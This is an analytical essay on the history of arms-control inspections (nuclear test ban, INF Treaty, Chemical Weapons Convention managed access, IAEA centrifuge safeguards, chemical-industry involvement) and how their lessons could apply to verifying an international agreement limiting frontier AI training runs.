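In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

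Soviet leaders had long suspected that compulsory inspections would be a cover for espionage. The Soviet Union and the United States also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. In 1963 they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

Daley argues that three and seven were both political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than results from seismology. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to describe how opponents of the ban used a real technical problem. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents could assume it was easy and declare the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and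 what would happen to a state that was caught.

Governments could have the same argument about AI. They would have to decide how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. An opponent of the agreement could insist on near-certainty about runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a large site could finish in hours. Someone who cared only about runs a hundred times larger could accept much simpler checks.

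### The missile inspections of 1987

In the early 1980s, the United States wanted the right to inspect Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere". According to Coe and Vaynman, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States would not have considered safe at home, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and look bad.

Moscow later became more willing to accept inspections. During the INF Treaty talks, Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, while the Americans were by then asking only to station inspectors at the gates. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019) confirm that most proposals for even more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side. Some of the offers were probably bluffs, but internal papers show that Soviet officials were seriously considering inspections.

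As a treaty came closer, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors learning the secrets of stealth aircraft and advanced radar. They nicknamed the old American demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it could have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA recommended giving up on-site inspections altogether. Washington abandoned the demand when it faced a real prospect of being inspected under the same rule. The Soviet offers were not the only reason, because Washington had been working on narrower inspections since 1986. In 1987 a Soviet spokesman, Gennadi Gerasimov, publicly welcomed the softer American position, according to Time.

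A government's demand for inspections is poor evidence that it would accept them at home. If Washington or Beijing called for strict inspections of AI data centers while expecting the other to refuse, observers would learn little about its real position until the other agreed.

The INF Treaty allowed intrusive inspections, but only at agreed places. The best known were by resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah. Votkinsk needed constant monitoring because it had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two looked so similar that inspectors had to check that no SS-20 left inside a slightly larger SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012).

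Opening every missile container would have shown whether it held an SS-20 or an SS-25, but it would also have exposed the SS-25's design. The two missiles had identical first stages but different second stages, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that could check the second stage through the closed container and reveal little else. Moscow still complained later that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than agreed.

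The Soviet change of mind only partly fits Coe and Vaynman's model. Soviet political leaders came to think that inspections would do little military harm, but they also concluded that the generals were mainly trying to hide waste and disorder. The head of the general staff warned the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", and the politicians overruled him. The model treats each state as a single player, but some refusals protect officials more than the country.

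An AI inspectorate could copy the scanner's principle and measure only what separates banned work from permitted work. But watching the gate wouldn't be enough, because a finished model can leave a data center through a cable, while a missile has to leave its factory on a truck or a train. The measuring equipment would have to be inside the building, much closer to the secrets.

### Better monitoring can reveal more

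The X-ray scanner made a deal easier because it revealed less to inspectors. Daley argues that better technology could make an AI agreement harder to reach. AI systems could combine harmless-looking reports of chip use with satellite images, power data, hiring records and scientific publications to work out when a company was running important experiments. The inspected state would also have to consider what more powerful systems might extract from the same data years later.

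He describes a cycle in which a state that fears such analysis hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Critics in the other country use this doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better monitoring technology can speed up the cycle because it improves spying as well as verification.

The cycle is possible, but Daley gives no example of a negotiation in which better instruments made agreement harder. Satellites and the X-ray scanner both helped. In the model, the outcome depends on whether new technology helps inspectors detect cheating more than it exposes secrets. Better analysis could also let inspectors reach the same confidence with less data.

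But there is good reason to take his warning seriously. The scanner made one narrow measurement of each missile, while a power meter that takes two readings a second produces 63 million readings a year at every site. If inspectors stored every reading, a rival could search the data again whenever its software improved.

Daley proposes a design rule he calls "filterability". The equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He says it remains conjecture whether this could work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Joint tests would help if they measured both how many violations a system catches and how much other information it reveals.

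Daley considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance but continue training. He thinks both might want this warning if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to bring a lasting, decisive advantage would have little reason to join, because the warning would help its rival respond. It would have even less reason to accept a halt, because it would also have to stop training.

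In Coe and Vaynman's model, the trailing state could in principle get the leader to agree by offering concessions elsewhere. But a leader that expected to win 90 of the 100 points at stake by racing would want at least 90 from a deal. It would also have to trust its rival to keep making the concessions after the lead had disappeared. A deal is easier to reach if the leader doubts that its advantage will last, or fears losing control of what it builds, because it then expects to gain less from racing.

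### Do opposed aims make arms control pointless?

Some critics think inspections are a distraction from the real problem. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) repeats the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France but doesn't need one. It would need one with Russia or China, but Trachtenberg thinks their aims differ too much from America's for an agreement to succeed.

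Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, apply this argument to AI. They expect China to sign an agreement in order to slow the United States down and then cheat, while American companies would have to obey the law. They also call verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any visible change in a country's inventory. They say Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing that passage.

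The INF Treaty is a strong counterexample to the general claim that opposed aims prevent arms control. Its two parties had opposed aims and threatened each other with nuclear weapons, yet they eliminated a whole class of missiles. They carried out more than 230 on-site inspections in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, one side's gain in the dispute is the other's loss, but the two can still make a deal because both want to avoid the cost of arming.

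If China is likely to cheat, that is a reason to refuse any agreement without good inspections. The example of the legal brief and the email is about how people use a finished model, but a limit on training would depend on chips and computation, which inspectors can at least partly measure.

Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a treaty doesn't change what a rival wants. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. The resident inspectors had left in 2001, so the dispute is little evidence of how well they did their job, but Russia was still interested in intermediate-range missiles after the inspections ended.

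Governments have to want a deal before anyone can design inspections for it. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that Cold War leaders recognized the danger of having no agreement only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that nothing comparable had happened in recent relations between the great powers. If a government seems eager to negotiate, its rival may also demand concessions on other disputes. A new crisis might lead governments to negotiate, but Weisiger warns that it could instead persuade one of them that brinkmanship works and that secrecy about its weapons is an advantage.

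## How does managed access protect secrets?

Governments with secrets to protect have already agreed, at least on paper, to let foreign inspectors into any building they control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and gives every member state the right to demand a short-notice visit, known as a challenge inspection, to any place in another member state. The host may limit what inspectors see, but it must then answer the accusation in some other way. Negotiators called this arrangement managed access.

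### From request to departure

The right to an inspection comes from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and the timetable is in Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Both are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty sends an inspection request to the head of the OPCW, which enforces the treaty, and to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The requesting state must name the country and the site, say which part of the treaty the other state may be breaking, and give the information behind its suspicion.

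The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three-quarters of all its members to find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) puts that majority at 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, and a member that abstains or misses the meeting in effect supports the inspection. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to vote against the inspection to stop it.

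The inspectors work for the OPCW, and none may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state. The accusing state may send an observer. The accused state can refuse to admit the observer, but the final report records the refusal.

The clock then runs from the team's arrival at an airport or other agreed point of entry:

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
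| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 hours | The inspectors reach the boundary |
| 108 hours | The host lets them inside |
| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay comes from negotiations over the boundary. The accuser draws a line around the site. The host may propose a different one, but it has to enclose everything inside the first, so the host cannot cut a building out of the search area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line stands.

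Including the advance notice, a host could have 120 hours to prepare. In *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Asada reports that several experts think this matters less than it seems, because chemical weapons production is very hard to clean up. Modern instruments could find traces of a nerve agent in the vessel used to make it, even after thorough scrubbing. At most sites the host has already declared, inspectors get in sooner. They must reach the boundary within 24 hours, and the briefing that follows can last no more than three, which makes 39 hours with the advance notice.

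While inspectors wait, they may take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide around the boundary and check departing vehicles. They may not search departing people or personal cars. During a trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, the shift changed and dozens of vehicles drove off, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. Tucker notes that, in theory, a host could send incriminating documents out in an employee's car.

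### What the host may hide

Once the inspectors are inside, they and the host negotiate over each place they want to see. The annex lists measures the host may take to protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers and other electronics
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data
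- restrict chemical analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products
- have inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms at random, which the treaty calls random selective access
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, a host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the suspicion by other means. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. At a small experimental plant, one inspector might walk through to confirm that nobody is making weapons there while the rest of the team waits at the door. The treaty also forbids the host from using its protections to conceal a violation.

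The inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, must not seek information clearly unrelated to the accusation, and must not keep irrelevant material they collect by accident. The host may ask the OPCW to keep unrelated confidential details out of the final report.

A host can use each managed-access measure to hide a violation as well as a legitimate secret. Tucker describes a fictional inspection that 28 experts from eight countries worked through in 2002. Thirty inspectors go to a chemical complex with about 50 buildings, in a country that the United States suspects of making nerve agents. The host uses the full 108 hours, then sends all the workers home, supposedly to help the inspectors move around, which leaves almost nobody to interview.

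At a research laboratory with 15 rooms, the host says that confidential government work is under way and lets the inspectors see five rooms, which they must choose at random. They find nothing. On the way out, the team leader notices what looks like a high-security area and asks to see it. The host refuses because the inspectors had not drawn the numbers of the rooms in that area.

If one of the 15 rooms held evidence, a random choice of five would include it only a third of the time. If five rooms held evidence, the chance of choosing at least one of them would be about 92%. Random selection therefore works much better for a row of identical storage bunkers, where a violation would probably fill several, than for a laboratory, where the evidence may be in only one room. Several of the experts thought the team should have walked through the whole building with the doors open before choosing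 its five rooms.

Chemical analysis involves a similar compromise. The OPCW's instruments use "blinding" software that hides part of each result to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the machine shows only whether it found a chemical on the treaty's lists. The chemist cannot see which chemical it found, whether the match was partial, or whether the machine is working properly. The software also ignores any chemical not on the lists, so it would miss a new kind of weapon. The workshop's report recommends running the full analysis in front of the host instead.

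In the fictional inspection, the inspectors find no banned chemicals, several questions go unanswered, and the host demands damages. The experts warned governments not to expect much more from a real inspection. A violator would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building full of weapons, because refusing to cooperate would harm it less than being caught. At most, inspectors could realistically find a pattern of discrepancies.

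### How "anytime, anywhere" became managed access

The first American proposal contained none of these protections. In 1984 George Bush, then vice president, took a draft treaty to Geneva that would have allowed inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* (1999) that this shocked other governments, because arms control had until then relied on satellites and spies. According to a U.S. Army article, the draft covered only places controlled by the inspected state's government. That included nearly every factory in the Soviet Union but excluded most American chemical plants, which were private.

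Britain looked for a version that it could accept at home. The British government told Parliament that the negotiations drew largely on a plan Britain had put forward in 1986 (Hansard, *Disarmament Policy*). Britain then tested the idea on its own military sites to find out whether it could show that it was complying while protecting its security interests, "particularly at sensitive sites" (Hansard, 1990). It presented the results in Geneva in July 1990.

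John Walker of the British Foreign Office later summarized the lessons at the 2002 workshop. The main lesson was that a host that prepares the site carefully can give inspectors some form of access to any building, however sensitive. He advised hosts to be as open as possible wherever they had nothing to protect, because this made inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. He also told hosts who did not know an answer to say nothing until they had found the right information, rather than guess. When hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors began to suspect that someone was steering them.

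Clumsy attempts at secrecy also caused trouble. In one British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had secret orders to gather intelligence. The hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection, so he called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information.

These trials are good evidence that a prepared host can protect secrets without shutting inspectors out, but weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a violator. Britain was testing its own ability to show innocence, and a government hiding weapons would have had more reason to mislead inspectors. The trials that several countries held before 2002 all used teams of only about ten people.

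By May 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer* was describing managed access as a possible compromise. On 15 July, the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed giving the host more control, with final approval of the boundary and more time before inspectors arrived. According to CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, unnamed Pentagon sources attributed Washington's position to concern that inspectors might use a vapor sample to identify special hardening chemicals in the skin of stealth aircraft.

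American officials became less keen on intrusive inspections when they thought about their own secret sites, as they had in the missile talks of the 1980s. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who followed the negotiations, estimated that the new proposal would make the treaty "no better than 10 or 15 percent" verifiable. Critics pointed out that the United States had not yet held a practice inspection under managed access at any of its most secret sites. France proposed stronger rules, with support from other Western countries and the Soviet Union.

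The final text, which negotiators finished in 1992, was a compromise. The host got the delay it wanted and the final say on the boundary, but had to give some access everywhere inside the line the accuser had drawn. The idea of "anytime, anywhere" survives in the right to request an inspection of any location, but what inspectors can see there depends on what they negotiate with the host.

### Routine inspections of chemical plants

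Challenge inspections were meant to be a backstop. Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites governments have declared, such as weapons stores and commercial plants that handle chemicals a weapons maker could use. Nobody has accused these plants of anything. Inspectors check whether the site matches its declaration and whether anyone is making banned chemicals there. They follow rules that the chemical industry helped to shape.

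The OPCW planned 132 industrial inspections for 2003 and was carrying out 241 a year shortly before the pandemic. By mid-2005 it had carried out more than 900 in 72 countries, and most went smoothly, according to Mathews in *The First Review Conference of the CWC*. The OPCW's confidentiality office received only three reports of procedural breaches in 2002, all minor, and none had led to the disclosure of confidential information. This record is encouraging for companies, although the office could count only the breaches that someone noticed and reported.

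Even in routine inspections, hosts could follow the rules to the letter and still keep inspectors from doing their work properly. Smithson describes an early visit in the United States during which inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. The hosts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop, because it was not on the treaty's list of approved equipment. On another visit, officials turned away equipment because the label on its security tape did not match the name in the paperwork.

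### An inspection nobody has requested

In 1992, some people involved in the treaty expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year. More than 29 years after the treaty took effect, there is no public record of any request for one.

The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have openly accused each other of breaking the treaty. At a 2003 conference of the treaty's members, the United States said that Iran had stockpiled chemical weapons, but did not ask for an inspection. Cuba had accused the United States of violations at the US base in Guantánamo Bay, also without asking for an inspection.

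After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. The OPCW did send a fact-finding team to Douma under a separate arrangement, and OPCW investigators later held the Syrian air force responsible. States have also preferred gentler methods with stronger opponents. In 2021, 45 countries sent Russia formal questions about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but none demanded to inspect a Russian laboratory.

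Asada gives four reasons why the United States in particular held back:

- An inspection that found nothing might seem to prove the suspect innocent, and would make it harder to justify other action.
- The accused state could demand an inspection in return. An American law of 1998 lets the president refuse one on national security grounds, but the treaty contains no such right, so a refusal would put the United States in breach.
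- The request might reveal how American intelligence had learned about the site.
- An accusation could damage relations with the suspected state.

Russia's protection of Syria also fits the pattern of powerful patrons that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. These reasons are all analysts' interpretations, and no government has published a decision not to request an inspection. Fear of retaliation explains American caution better than it explains the caution of a small country with no secret sites. Every accuser risks an inconclusive result, and managed access increases that risk because each covered machine leaves a doubt that the accuser must later explain.

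Governments are also reluctant to request an inspection because the only way to get one is to suggest publicly that another state has broken the treaty. India compared such a visit to entering someone else's house and argued that it should never become routine, while Britain thought that regular use would make the threat of inspection more credible. In 1989 Britain proposed a milder inspection that would involve no accusation, but developing countries rejected it, partly because they did not want more visits to their factories.

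Two other agreements lend some support to Britain's view. Under European rules on military exercises adopted in 1986, a state that wanted an inspection had to doubt another's compliance and give its reasons. Inspections became routine anyway, and the participants dropped both conditions in 1994. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that lets its inspectors visit additional places to clear up a question or inconsistency, without alleging a violation. An AI agreement would probably get more use out of short-notice visits if inspectors could make some at random.

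### Centrifuges behind screens

The IAEA also has experience with commercial secrets. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium, in which the share of one form of the metal has been raised. Many plants enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin very fast and are linked by pipes into groups called cascades. Fuel for a power station is usually enriched to less than 5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same machines can produce both if the operator changes the piping or passes the uranium through repeatedly.

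In the late 1970s, the companies that owned uranium-enrichment centrifuge technology did not want inspectors to see their machines. The IAEA could measure the uranium that entered and left a plant, but inspectors who never entered the cascade halls could miss a secret change in the piping. From 1980 to 1983, Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany worked on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

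The agreement allowed inspectors a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls each year. The operator had to admit them within two hours of a request, which was too little time to undo a large change in the piping. Inspectors walked an agreed route, compared the pipes with what they had seen before and measured radiation to check the uranium's enrichment. None of these checks required them to know how the centrifuges worked.

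Brazil tested the limits of managed access in 2004 at its new enrichment plant in Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. It put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see behind them, saying it had to protect a Brazilian design. Some outside experts suspected that Brazil was hiding where parts of the design had come from. After months of talks, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves.

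The compromise worked because the IAEA wanted to know where the uranium went and how enriched it was, while Brazil wanted to hide the centrifuges that enriched it. Inspectors could follow the pipes and weigh the uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge.

### The same rules at an AI campus

Suppose states have let frontier training resume up to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. One state suspects that a campus in another country, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, has just finished an undeclared run above the limit, which would have taken at least 29 days. It requests a challenge inspection under rules borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

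The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China each a veto over challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention's voting rule would instead favor the accuser. Neither the accuser nor the accused could vote, so if the council had only those two members, nobody could stop the inspection. However, the inspectors would have to come from other countries, and most people with experience of frontier training work for American or Chinese companies.

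The campus is a declared site, so the operator has 39 hours to prepare. In that time it could copy the model to another site, since two terabytes of weights would take less than three minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. It could then delete the originals, edit the logs and set the chips to answer users' questions. An employee could also carry the weights home on a drive, because the chemical rules do not allow searches of people who leave. The rules on watching the exits apply to vehicles and would not stop a transfer over a data cable.

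At the fence, the inspectors can take air and soil samples, but training leaves no residue there. If the host agrees, they can also measure the site's power use, which now looks like that of ordinary inference. Inside, they check the chips against the register and find them all in place.

A data-center operator could use the protections listed in the chemical treaty: covering the racks, removing papers from the offices, logging off the computers that manage the cluster, and letting inspectors open only 50 of the 1,000 racks, chosen at random. Even if a forbidden training run had used every rack, the inspectors couldn't detect it by looking inside those 50, because the chips and cables look the same after any workload. Inspectors who open a storage bunker under the chemical treaty can at least see whether it contains shells.

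After 84 hours, the inspectors could truthfully report that they had visited every hall and found no undeclared chips, but they still would not know whether the run had taken place.

At a chemical plant, a host can log off its computers because the main evidence is in the tanks, the pipes and the waste. Inspectors do audit production records and invoices, but mainly to check the host's account and decide where to look next. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in recovering data from computers. At an AI campus, the logs and saved versions of the model are the main evidence of what the chips did last month, so inspectors can't verify that work if the host can log off the computers that hold them.

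The host would not strictly have the right to hide the log of a forbidden training run, because the chemical rules protect only information unrelated to the treaty. But inspectors cannot tell which records are related until someone has read them. A single log might list the suspected run alongside a hospital's private data, a bank's requests and a military project. The operator would say that it had to hide the other entries, and the inspectors would have to rely on its description of them. At Resende, by contrast, inspectors could see where the pipes went without looking behind the panels.

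The host's duty to answer the accusation by other means would become the most important part of the rules. The host could let a few inspectors search the logs on site, under supervision and without taking copies. It could also re-run samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, or use equipment that shows inspectors only the agreed information. Records from outside the campus could help too. For example, an electricity supplier may have its own readings for the month in question, which the operator would find harder to alter than its own logs unless its government ordered the supplier to help.

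An AI agreement could therefore keep most of the chemical procedure, but it would need a different rule about computers. From the moment the host received notice, the operator would have to preserve every log and saved model, and inspectors would need a way to check that it had. The OPCW left digital cameras off its list of approved equipment because people could alter the images too easily, and logs have the same weakness. Operators could give the inspectorate a daily digital fingerprint of their logs, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them. Inspectors could then detect later edits but not entries that were false from the start, so they would still need their own power readings or network samples from the weeks before the accusation.

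## Why did chemical companies support inspections?

Chemical companies helped write the rules for OPCW inspections of their facilities, and American companies then pressed the Senate to approve them. Part of the American chemical industry had made poison gas in the First World War, and it had earlier lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by a research office of the US Congress, traces the industry's change of position to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

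### From worry to support

In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began supporting talks on a chemical weapons ban. In October 1987 its board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty. The association set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, which met regularly with American officials. Will Carpenter, a vice president of Monsanto's agricultural group, chaired the working group and testified on the treaty at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992).

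Throughout these years, companies worried most about trade secrets. The basic recipes for common chemicals are public, so a company's advantage often lies in small refinements, such as a better catalyst or a slight temperature change at one step. Many companies leave these refinements unpatented because a patent has to disclose the invention. A trained chemical engineer walking through a plant could work out some of them from the gauges, labels and pipe layout.

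Chemical companies had reason to fear spies. Rohm and Haas spent more than five years tracing a stolen formula for latex paint to an Australian competitor. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal their secrets, and six of the incidents cost them $86.25 million in total. The survey probably overstates how common theft was, since only 246 of the 5,000 companies surveyed across all industries replied, and victims had more reason to answer.

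But in the same survey, current or former employees were involved in 37% of the incidents at chemical companies, which suggests that spies had easier methods than joining an inspection team. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that bribing or hiring an employee would almost certainly be easier than corrupting an international inspector, and that inspections would add only slightly to the risk. Companies could accept a small extra risk if they had some control over the rules.

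### Working with the negotiators

By the late 1980s the treaty talks had stalled, partly over how to distinguish weapons-related chemicals from those in ordinary industrial use. Australia called a conference of governments and companies to break the impasse, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra in September 1989, and the industry delegates represented about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity.

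The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the big producers had previously disagreed about inspections. In Canberra, trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments for a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Australia's chief industry delegate called it the first statement the global chemical industry had made on any subject. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) reports that many of the associations also offered to monitor themselves.

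An international industry group then met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva. Carpenter later said the companies had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what would work technically. He had an interest in saying so, but the industry's proposals were detailed and some of them changed the treaty.

One of these proposals was to inspect more plants. The draft treaty focused on plants that made certain listed chemicals, and most of these were in Western countries. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts suggested random inspections of any plant that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Each plant would then have a low chance of a visit, and competitors in other countries would share the burden. In return, the companies wanted procedures that protected their business secrets.

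The negotiators widened the inspections, though less than the companies had asked. The US government at first favored the industry's plan, then realized that the plan would open some highly sensitive military sites to routine inspection and argued for narrower coverage than American companies wanted. Some developing countries also wanted narrower coverage, to protect their young chemical industries.

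### Trial inspections at working plants

Governments tested the draft rules at their own military sites and at commercial plants, and had held more than 200 trial inspections by 1993. The United States had held seven, two of which were simulations.

The first American trial inspection took place in February 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia. The plant made DMMP, a flame-retardant ingredient that can also be used to make nerve agents. Six inspectors spent two and a half days there. Two of them compared the year's deliveries of the main raw material with the plant's products and stocks, then checked the totals against daily reactor logs. The others examined equipment, interviewed operators and took samples. The figures agreed to within 1%, and the inspectors found no sign that anyone had diverted chemicals, according to the American report to the Conference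 on Disarmament (1989), the forum negotiating the treaty. Akzo put its own costs at about $10,000, mostly for managers' time.

West German inspectors had a more complicated plant to check that month. It made the listed chemical for only a few weeks a year and produced about 30 other substances in the same equipment. The managers covered the names of suppliers and customers in the business papers, and the temperatures, pressures and reaction times in the plant's diary. Five inspectors could still confirm in one day how much of the chemical the plant had made and sold, and they left all the documents about quantities locked up on the premises.

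This result was important to companies because inspectors needed to know quantities, not the recipes that contained the most valuable secrets. Companies still had to reveal some confidential information, such as production figures, but they could keep most of it inside the plant.

Monsanto tested the risk of spying more directly at its herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, in September 1990. The trial inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and was assigned to steal its secrets. By looking around and reading records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. His task was easier than a real spy's would have been, because he had two and a half days to concentrate on it, no inspection duties, and less supervision than the rest of the team.

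Dutch inspectors found that the process they were checking could run in most of the site's more than 100 reactors, although the company used only a few that had equipment for trapping ammonia. An inspector who looked at one declared reactor could therefore confirm what happened to the declared chemical but might miss a weapon being made in another reactor.

Like Britain's trials at its military sites, the trials at commercial plants were a poor test of whether inspectors could detect cheating. American officials warned after the Akzo visit that a plant could keep two sets of books, or make a batch without recording it. The West Germans thought a large company's records were too interconnected for anyone to falsify much, but did not think this was true of small firms. Neither government had tested this. At Akzo, nobody had planted false records, two of the six inspectors were the company's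 own employees, and the two sides had agreed on the date three weeks ahead.

Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, reviewed more than 40 trials and noted that only citizens of the host country had taken part. However, Soviet delegations visited the Akzo plant and a DuPont plant in New Jersey in the year before June 1991, under a separate agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union.

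### What companies won

The final treaty puts chemicals of concern on three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, contains weapons agents and their last-stage ingredients, which have little or no commercial use. Most companies are affected by the rules for less dangerous chemicals:

| What the plant makes | Yearly production that makes a plant liable to inspection | Notice of a routine visit | Longest routine visit |
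|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: possible weapons agents and key ingredients, with low to moderate commercial use | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: old weapons agents and other ingredients, with high commercial use | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 metric tons | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Inspectors can make at most two routine visits a year to any plant site in these three groups. Schedule 2 plants normally have a negotiated facility agreement, which sets out in advance which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read and where they may take samples. The chemical industry strongly supported these agreements because they let each company arrange to protect its own secrets before inspectors arrived.

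Companies also won an annex on confidentiality. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and see business secrets only if their work requires it. Industry also proposed the treaty's limits on chemical analysis and a plant's right to ask for samples to be analyzed on site. Governments can reject individual inspectors they do not trust.

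Governments share the credit for these protections with the industry. Greco notes that France proposed the confidentiality annex in 1989, and governments had military secrets to protect. Companies also didn't get everything they wanted. They had to pay for their own preparations, and the 1991 draft of the annex already ruled out holding the OPCW responsible if one of its staff leaked a secret. American companies wanted the US government to cover such losses, but it had no obligation to do so.

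### Which motives mattered

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons for the CMA's support from 1978 on. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they would lose no business under a ban. They preferred to help shape the treaty rather than live with one written by others. Supporting a ban was also good for their image, and opposing it would have been very bad for it. This is partly the industry's own account, since Carpenter sat on the study's advisory panel and a CMA lawyer was one of its reviewers.

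The companies' actions best support the second reason. Executives spent years on inspection procedures, opened plants for trials and proposed specific changes. If they had only wanted good publicity, they could have issued a statement and left the details to diplomats. Concern for reputation probably explains why companies didn't fight the treaty. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment expected them to avoid opposing it in public, even if they disliked some of the terms, because a ban was so popular.

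Export controls became a motive later. In July 1989 a British minister told Parliament that Britain and other producers had restricted certain chemical exports pending a ban with inspections (Hansard, 1989). The United States moved to tighten its own controls from November 1990, according to the congressional audit office (GAO, 1991). Dow Chemical complained that American controls made it harder to supply customers and its own subsidiaries. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the hope of looser controls gave companies a strong incentive to support the treaty, but warned that the existing controls might last another decade. The hope of looser controls may have strengthened the industry's support around 1990, but it cannot explain why that support began in 1978.

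The treaty's trade restrictions became important even later. Starting three years after the treaty took effect, members could sell Schedule 2 chemicals only to other members. In 1993 this seemed unlikely to hurt American companies, because the countries expected to stay out, such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea, bought little from them. But the treaty was due to take effect in April 1997 with or without the United States, and if the Senate refused to approve it, the restrictions would apply to American companies.

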